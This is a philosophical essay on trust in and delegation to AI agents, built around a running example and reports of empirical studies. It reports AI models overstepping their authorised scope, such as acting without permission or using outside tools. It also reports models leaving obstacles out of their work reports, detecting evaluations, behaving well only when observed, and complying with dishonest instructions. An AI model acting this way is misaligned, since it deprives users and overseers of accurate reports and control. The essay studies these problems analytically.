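Donati seeks a position between treating AI systems as persons and treating them as mere objects, like shelves. She points out that a self-driving car may have to make decisions that affect who lives and who dies. A collapsing bridge also kills people, so the size of the harm can't be what sets the car apart. Donati considers a similar objection about landmines and answers that an autonomous weapon, unlike a mine, assesses the situation and decides whether to attack. Her argument therefore depends on discretion,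 which Baier also made central to entrusting. A system with discretion gives people more to worry about than a shelf does, but it doesn't follow that the system can wrong them.

### Trust as not asking

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people can trust objects in a sense that goes well beyond reliance. He defines trusting something to do a task as having an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. A person with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will work and to deflect questions about whether she should accept this, though strong evidence can still make her reconsider.

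A runner crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground, but she tests each step. She trusts the ground when she can run without thinking about it. Likewise, a novice climber may know that modern ropes hardly ever break and still be unable to stop worrying. Nguyen describes a training method in which climbers fall on purpose, over and over, until being caught by the rope bores them. Nguyen thinks they come to trust the rope, even though their opinion of it may not change at all.

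His most persuasive case involves people. Another driver lost control and hit his car head-on. Afterwards he relied on other drivers as much as before, and would have rated their goodwill the same. But he could no longer put his doubts about them out of his mind. If he lost some trust, as he says he did, then trust cannot consist only of reliance and a good opinion.

In Nguyen's view, people need this attitude because they cannot check everything. They adopt it towards their own memory, and they can extend it to a calendar or a search engine, which then guides what they do almost as directly as memory does. He also uses it to explain betrayal by objects. People say that their memory or their hands have betrayed them, though neither made a promise, because something they treated as part of themselves has stopped working as a part should. A collapsing shelf is only annoying, since people don't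 build shelves into how they think and act, but a car whose steering suddenly fails provokes a sharper reaction.

Ryan could object that this is alienation, and that nobody owes Ines an apology when her memory fails. Nguyen partly agrees, in that he says objects cannot deserve moral criticism and allows that the reaction may be close to betrayal but not quite the same. He offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust, alongside trust in agents. On this view, Ines can trust her AI agent as she trusts her memory, even if Ryan is right that it can't owe her anything.

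Other recent work also separates trust from expectations of goodwill. Coliva does so with her idea of hinge trust. Wacquez and colleagues deny that robots meet the conditions for trust between people, and suggest studying trust in robots as an unreflective way of dealing with the world. *Contextual Trust*, an undergraduate thesis by Kearns (2022), adds that the unquestioning attitude can depend on circumstances. For example, a friend may be safe to leave alone with a car in the suburbs but not in the city. Similarly, Ines might leave her agent unchecked when it sets alarms but read every word before it cancels a ticket.

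An agent can fail to check another's work without having this attitude. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* finds that in ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which several AI agents write software together, later agents accept earlier agents' output with little validation of its meaning. An agent that never checks because nobody gave it a way to do so relies on that output, but it need not be disposed to resist questions about it.

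### What has to be true of the trustee

Ryan says that AI lacks the capacity to be trusted, and also that people who place trust in it have misplaced their trust. But people can only misplace their trust in AI if they do trust it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. Hawley defines trust only by what the trustor believes and does. By that definition, Ines trusts the agent if she believes that it has committed itself to waking her and relies on it to keep its word, even if it is incapable of committing itself to anything.

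Ryan's argument is therefore better understood as showing that trust in a machine is never fitting. Mark Coeckelbergh holds that people can have "quasi-trust" in machines that merely appear to them as social partners. Ryan objects that such trust misleads people about what the machine is and helps companies avoid responsibility. These are reasons to discourage quasi-trust, but they don't show that nobody has it.

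The three views differ most clearly over what the trustee must be like for trust to be fitting. Ryan holds that it must have real motives or be able to answer for what it does. On the layered account, Ines's beliefs about its competence and disposition must be accurate, which they can be with a machine. Nguyen requires even less, since a rope deserves an unquestioning attitude if it is safe enough to stop thinking about, even though it has no goals or beliefs.

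Philosophers who tie trust to goodwill need not rule out ever trusting an AI system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Karen Jones's 1996 remark that machinery can only be relied on, whereas agents, "natural or artificial", can be trusted. By "artificial" she may have meant firms and government bodies, which she mentions in the same passage, but she requires a trusted agent to have a will without specifying what that will must be made of.

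### When an agent says it will

The AI agent told Ines that it would take care of her flight. This reply had some of the effects of a promise. It gave her an idea of what to expect, and if the agent consults its earlier replies as it works, having made this one may make it more likely to do what it said. If agents of this kind nearly always did what they said they would, the reply would also be good evidence that the agent would follow through. On the layered account, that is enough to raise her trust.

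But a commitment also has to bind someone. If Tom forgets his promise, it still binds him, and he owes Ines an apology for forgetting. If the agent loses the record of the conversation, it is hard to see what the promise would still bind. The agent might produce an apology the next day, but it would give nothing up in apologizing. These are reasons to doubt that the agent made a commitment, although they don't prove that no program could make one.

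Perhaps the commitment belongs to the company that provides the agent. When an airline's website confirms a booking, the airline has committed to carrying the passenger, even if no employee has read her name. The company could similarly commit to answering for every task the agent accepts. If it has committed only to supplying a carefully made product, nobody may have committed to waking Ines at five, because the company, which is able to make that commitment, hasn't made it, and the agent that said it would wake her may be unable to commit itself.

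Suppose the agent reads an email saying that her meeting might move to Friday, infers that she no longer needs to travel, and cancels the alarm and the taxi. The meeting isn't moved, and she misses it. Andreas Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to take responsibility for what it does. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a car manufacturer to deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made its own decision. He holds that those who develop and use AI remain responsible, and that if this makes them more cautious, it should.

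Ines also owes Marta an explanation for the missing taxi, because her instruction was as open as telling Tom to make sure she caught her plane.

Ryan's reply explains who should repair the damage better than it explains who is to blame. The company may have tested the agent thoroughly, and perhaps no reasonable test would have revealed this mistake. The law could still require the company to compensate Ines. But if nobody was careless or dishonest, it is hard to say that anybody betrayed her. Ryan says that when AI harms someone, the people who developed or used it have breached that person's trust by not taking adequate precautions, but this is true only if they should have taken further precautions.

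### Trusting the developer

Ryan also thinks trust in companies explains much of what looks like trust in their systems. Jeff Buechner and Tavani had argued that people can trust a network, such as an eBay auction, that includes programs. Ryan answers that users trust eBay and its employees but only rely on the website and its algorithms. Sanford Goldberg similarly argues that people react so strongly when their devices fail because they hold the designers to account.

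Nguyen has two replies. First, a climber who wonders whether to trust an old rope wants to know what the rope has been through, not what its manufacturer intended. Second, the people who build machine-learning systems often don't understand how those systems work, so trust in the builders does not settle what their systems will do.

Ines's case supports him, because she could trust either the developer or the system more than the other. She might think the company is honest and careful, but set her clock anyway because the agent has confused time zones twice. Or she might expect the company to sell her diary to anyone who asked, but leave the agent unchecked because it has woken her on two hundred mornings.

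However, an AI agent's developer matters more than a rope's manufacturer, who cannot alter the rope after selling it, because the developer may be able to change the agent overnight. Nguyen has the same worry about search engines, which can change how they work without users noticing. Ines can use the past two hundred mornings to predict how the agent will behave tomorrow only if it is still much the same. So if she doesn't check it after an update, she is relying on the company's care as well as the agent's record, whether or not she has thought about either.

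### Evidence about motives and self-governance

No amount of good performance would persuade Ryan that a machine deserves trust, because he accepts that a machine might act like a caring person without caring. He would need evidence that it feels something. Its statements about its feelings would not be enough, since a language model could have learned to make them from human writing.

Some accounts of trust set conditions that are easier to test. Jones's later definition of trustworthiness, for example, requires an agent to treat being counted on as a reason to act. Researchers could give an AI agent the same task many times, tell it in half of the trials that somebody is counting on the result, and give it no sign that anyone is watching. If it took more care in those trials, even when this interfered with another of its goals, that would be some evidence that it responds to being counted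 on. Fossa would want to see it weigh its assigned purpose against others and sometimes refuse for its own reasons. To count as answerable, it would probably also have to keep its commitments across conversations and give the real causes of its failures.

But an agent that could set its own purposes could put them ahead of Ines's. The independence that might make it fit for trust in Fossa's sense would also let it betray her. If she only wants to wake up on time, she may prefer a system that lacks this independence and so cannot be trusted in that sense.

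On the layered account, evidence about motives affects how much she should trust the agent. If it works carefully only when it detects an observer, she should trust it less while she is asleep, however well it performs during the day. A supporter of this account would have reason to stop talking about trust only if the agent had no stable tendencies to evaluate, for example if trivial rewording of a request made it act quite differently.

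For Nguyen, such evidence affects whether Ines is wise to stop asking questions, not whether she has stopped. But he also gives a reason to think that signs of self-governance would change the kind of trust she could have. He suggests that farmers don't seem to feel betrayed by the weather, probably because it is so clearly independent of them that they never try to make it part of themselves. A phone, by contrast, seems designed to do what its owner wants. If Ines came to believe that her agent had aims of its own, she would find it harder to treat it like her memory. She would have to ask, as she once did about Tom, whether it wanted to wake her and would still want to at five in the morning.

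## How people count on and delegate to AI agents

Ines let her agent run her sixth morning, but that decision doesn't show how highly she thinks of it or how readily she would take its advice. Researchers who study how people use AI measure these things separately:

- Stated trust: people fill in a questionnaire, for example by rating from 1 to 7 how dependable they find a system.
- Reliance: people answer a question, see the system's advice, and may then change their answer.
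- Delegation: people choose between doing a task themselves and handing it over.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can express reliance as the fraction of the distance someone moves towards the advice:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If Ines guesses that the drive to the airport takes 40 minutes, the agent suggests 60, and she settles on 55, she has moved 15 of the 20 minutes toward the agent's estimate, a ratio of 0.75.

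This measure misses reliance people haven't noticed. It also doesn't show what they believe. Ines might follow the advice only because working out the answer herself would take an hour.

Whether people delegate to an agent depends on their alternatives as well as their opinion of the agent. If Ines gives the agent a 90 per cent chance of waking her, she should use her clock when it works and the agent when the clock is broken. Her answer on the questionnaire could be the same in both cases, even though her choice differs.

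None of the three measures shows whether people rely on a system when they should. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them right, and two people each follow 80. One follows exactly the right ones. The other chooses at random, and so follows about 16 wrong pieces of advice and rejects about 16 right ones. Both rely on the system equally often, but only the first can tell good advice from bad. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses the term "trust calibration" for matching the trust placed in an agent to its real capabilities.

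People's opinions of a tool can also differ from what it does for them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers thought well of early code-completion tools that had little or no measurable effect. Results from later studies of AI's effect on programming vary widely. Developers in controlled experiments finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI, while experienced open-source developers in a field study worked 19 per cent slower.

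### What people ask a machine to do

The way a person gives instructions when she delegates can affect her honesty. Nils Köbis and colleagues published experiments on this in *Nature* in 2025. In the preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, people instructed machine agents to carry out tasks in which it was possible to earn more money by cheating.

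To see how the type of instruction could matter, suppose Ines's employer pays her for each hour she spends travelling, and she has an agent fill in the claims. She could instruct it in several ways:

- by a rule: "Add two hours to every trip";
- by examples: she gives it a set of old claims, some of them padded, and it learns the pattern (this is supervised learning);
- by a goal: she tells it to put getting the most money ahead of getting the hours right.

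A person could get a machine to make the same false claim by giving it a rule, examples or a broad goal, but they would have to spell out the lie only when writing the rule. Köbis and colleagues found that people asked for more cheating when they could use examples or broad goals instead of telling the machine what to do.

This held whether people chose to delegate or had to. Since it appeared even when everyone had to delegate, the type of instruction itself seems to make a difference, rather than just dishonest people being keener to delegate. One plausible explanation is that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without thinking of themselves as lying. Some may also not have foreseen what their examples or goals would lead to.

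The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that machines were often more willing than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. People did not always ask machines for more cheating than they asked of human agents, so part of the danger comes from the machines' greater willingness to comply. Explicit prohibitions written for the task made the machines comply less, but usually did not stop them altogether.

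These experiments suggest that open delegation attracts people for a less respectable reason than the freedom it gives the delegate to deal with the unexpected. Ines is responsible for the false claim under Norman and Reed's principle, however she brought it about. But her employer has lost a safeguard it may never have noticed, since a human assistant might have refused to pad the hours or told someone. Even an employer who had never thought about assistants' scruples would have been relying on them.

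### How often an agent succeeds, and at what

To count on an agent, Ines must expect it to succeed, which takes more than knowing that it can do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how large the difference can be between being able to do a task and doing it reliably. METR, a research organisation, tests AI models on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, normally runs the agent on it six times, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined in the same way. Both measure how long the work would take a human expert, and the agent is typically several times faster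 when it succeeds.

On 8 May 2026, METR reported a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be quite different. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives an 80 per cent horizon of a little over three hours, but this is a second-hand figure from a news aggregator and deserves some caution. If both figures are roughly right, the tasks that the model fails one time in five are about a fifth as long as those it fails half the time.

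Many plans need better odds than four in five. For a rough idea of what this means, take the horizons as 16 hours and 3 hours, and assume that each halving of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. The odds of success on a task lasting *t* hours are then

(16 / *t*)^0.83

because 16/3 raised to the power 0.83 is about 4, and odds of 4 to 1 are the same as 80 per cent. When Ines needed Tom to be 75 per cent reliable, the odds had to be 3 to 1, which the formula gives for tasks of about four and a quarter hours. When she had a good clock and needed about 97.4 per cent, the odds had to be more than 37 to 1. The formula gives those only for tasks of about 12 minutes.

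The 12-minute figure is an illustration. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend over time. Even so, someone who hears that an agent can do a 16-hour task could easily delegate far more work than she can risk having go wrong.

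An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks the agent fails at. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds on the mixed tasks half the time, someone who can't tell which tasks are which can expect it to succeed half the time overall. A second try raises this only to about 58 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if each try at any task had an independent 50 per cent chance. A person who has learned to recognise the tasks it always succeeds on can count on it for those and do the others herself, so she can count on it for more than a newcomer to the same agent can.

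Agents are harder to predict in ordinary work than in these tests. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when METR's researchers judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Catching Ines's plane depends on another passenger, a taxi company and an employer who may move the meeting, so a score on well-specified programming problems is little help in predicting it.

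What happens when the agent fails also affects whether she can count on it. Suppose it succeeds in waking her 80 per cent of the time. If it can't sound the alarm, it is supposed to message her sister, who is always up early and manages to wake Ines nine times out of ten. If the agent always sends the message, then Ines wakes up

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98

of the time, which is above her threshold of 97.4 per cent. If it reports only half its failures, the figure is 89 per cent, and she should set the clock. The agent is equally good at waking her in both cases. She can leave the job to the first one because it is honest about failing.

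### More capable and less dependable

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems of this sort. The company had designed the model to handle more complex tasks without human help and planned to launch it in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed it would hold the model back.

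The fullest account is in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at doing difficult tasks from start to finish. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and at what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. It would carry on with a task without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

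Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish competence from disposition, and the distinction fits this case well. The model had become more competent but less disposed to stay within its task and report accurately. A customer who judged it only by finished tasks would probably have preferred it to its predecessor. A questionnaire that asked for a single rating of how much people trusted it would have combined the two changes.

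The case is harder to fit into their formula for the degree of trust, which multiplies ability and persistence, so that more of either always raises the total. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from being "lazy", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Suppose the taxi company Ines normally uses has no cars. A lazy agent tells her so and stops. A more persistent one finds another company, which is what she wanted. An even more persistent agent that is careless about limits might charge the ride to her employer's account. Persistence makes the agent more useful to Ines only up to a point, after which she would rather it gave up.

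The formula can allow for this if the task τ includes the limits, so that a ride charged to the wrong account counts as a failure. But then Ines has to know the limits, and in open delegation she has left many of them unstated. Falcone and Castelfranchi's idea of entitlement helps because it depends on a shared understanding of how far the delegate may use his initiative. Tom knows without being told that he shouldn't pay for her taxi with her employer's money, but Ines can't assume that a new agent does.

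OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as more capable and better at following users' directions when producing slides, documents and spreadsheets. But Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), citing the safety document OpenAI published with the model, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, more often leave out obstacles they met when reporting on their work. OpenAI said it was investigating why.

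An omission of this kind can mislead someone even if every sentence in the report is true. The agent tells Ines that it has booked a taxi, but not that two companies turned it down and the third will confirm only at five in the morning. If she knew, she would ask Marta's husband for a lift as a backup. She knows the agent has a good record of completed bookings, but she doesn't know how close each one came to failing.

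The document also describes GPT-6.2 Astra as showing more signs of recognising when someone is evaluating it, which makes its disposition harder to test. A model that stays within its limits during a test might do so partly because it has detected the test. OpenAI has also built a central system, called Control Room, that monitors its models and can stop them. This is a reasonable precaution when nobody can fully verify a model's disposition. It protects people much as Ines's phone protected her from the taxi driver's detours, but it doesn't improve their opinion of the models.

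### When agents delegate to other agents

Ines's agent may pass part of its work to other agents. It could ask the taxi company's agent for a car, and that agent could ask a third one to find a driver. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a conceptual framework, with rules for such chains, but do not test it in experiments.

The paper defines delegation as a series of decisions about who does a task, which also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability and sets up trust between the parties. This definition is close to strict delegation, or to delegation in an organisation, and excludes weak delegation.

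In their framework, an agent should have no more authority than its task needs. An agent that passes on part of a task should also pass on only part of its permissions. Ines may have given her agent access to her calendar, email and bank card, but the taxi company's agent needs only a time, an address and perhaps a payment limit. This limits the damage if someone takes control of the last agent in the chain. Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to earn authority gradually. An agent with a short or poor record would work under spending caps and compulsory oversight, while one with a good record would need little supervision. They would be stricter about actions that nobody can undo, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, than about mistakes an agent can correct, such as setting an alarm for the wrong time.

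They use "trust" less consistently. They first define it as the delegator's degree of belief that an agent can do the task in line with her stated limits and unstated intentions. Later they call it a private threshold that the delegator sets, which an agent with a good public reputation may still fail to meet. In Coleman's terms, the belief is *p*, and the threshold is the value *p* must exceed, which depends on the stakes. The first definition also combines ability and respect for limits in one figure, so GPT-6.1 Astra's improvement in one could hide its decline in the other.

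Tomašev and colleagues think a delegator needs much less trust when she can check the result. They propose that agents delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome, and keep dividing tasks until this is possible. This works well for code that has to pass a set of tests. But checking each part can miss mistakes in how the parts fit together. When Tom moved Ines's taxi, he could have verified the new booking and the new time, and Marta would still not have been ready.

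Each agent in a chain of delegation is responsible for failures further down the chain. If agent A delegates to B, and B to C, then A holds B liable for a failure that began with C, and B can seek compensation from C. This agrees with Norman and Reed's logic, although Tomašev and colleagues also speak of a transfer of responsibility.

A usually can't watch C directly, so it relies on B to check C's work and send a signed report. Suppose C makes mistakes in 10 out of 100 jobs and B catches 8 of them. The other 2 reach A with B's assurance that the work is correct. If B also tends to leave difficulties out of its reports, A may never learn about the 8 mistakes B caught either, and will think C is more reliable than it is. The signature proves who sent the report, but not that the report is complete.

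When agents delegate to other agents, Ines may also depend on each one in a different way. She delegated the morning to her own agent and is counting on it. She has never heard of the agent that finds the driver, but she will miss her plane if it fails, so she relies on it as she relied on the shutter on her first trip. The last link might be a person. Tomašev and colleagues include delegation from AI to humans, and Ines's agent could write to Tom asking him to knock. If he agrees, he has made a commitment for her benefit that she doesn't know about.

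Misunderstandings can also pass along a chain. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate follows without thinking critically about them. If each agent complies with anything that breaks no explicit rule, a small error about what Ines wanted can pass through all of them. They want agents to stop and ask when a request is permissible but ambiguous. But if agents ask for approval too often, people start to approve without reading.

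For long delegation chains, they propose points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. They also suggest requiring agents to put down a deposit that they lose if their work is bad.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that liability can restrain AI agents as it restrains people. People are less likely to misuse delegated authority when they may have to answer for it. When an AI agent misuses authority, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. If the agent forfeits a deposit, for example, it loses somebody else's money. This may still help, because it gives the owner a reason to deploy a better agent or supervise it more closely. But the threat works through the owner, who may not be watching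 when the agent chooses what to do. The paper concludes that the practical question is how much authority a system may use without review, and that the answer should start by setting limits on that authority.

### A company that set a target

People may not have enough time for review. This happened at a software company of several hundred engineers that He and colleagues studied. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer got merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. The researchers analysed records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

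The company's output nearly doubled by one count and more than doubled by others. Among developers with at least three active months, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of this to individual developers' use of AI. Their main estimate is a gain of about 46 per cent, most of it associated with accumulated use over many months. Some of their alternative methods give smaller and less certain effects, and developers were not randomly assigned to use AI.

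The developers were only partly obliged to depend on AI. The company set a target for output and encouraged AI use, but 113 of the 564 developers in the main analysis never adopted the tools. An engineer could write code without AI both before and after June 2025, but the target changed her goal. If she could not double her output alone, the target made her depend on AI to meet it, just as booking an early flight made Ines depend on Tom. Coinbase, which He and colleagues mention for comparison, is a clearer case of obligation because it dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

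Code reviewers were more constrained. By the end of the period, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. Even reviewers with no interest in AI had to deal with what their colleagues produced with it.

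| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approval by a human without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the increase in unreviewed code and obscure an increase in reviewed code, because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, and the number that humans reviewed rose from 89 to about 211.

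Approval without comment doesn't show that the reviewers had come to trust AI. They may have read the changes and found nothing wrong, or they may have had 20 more waiting. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, and allowed for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9 per cent more human comments after the target was set and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging. The AI-written changes may have been harder in some way the records missed, but the comparison suggests that reviewers were no less careful with AI's work, when they looked at it, than with other code. The company was relying on AI much more, and much of that reliance came from a shortage of reviewers and from decisions about which changes needed a human reviewer.

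So far, the code has not obviously gotten worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss a slow decline, such as code becoming harder to understand and maintain. The records show only what reviewers approved and how long they took, so finding out what they thought of the AI would have required asking them.
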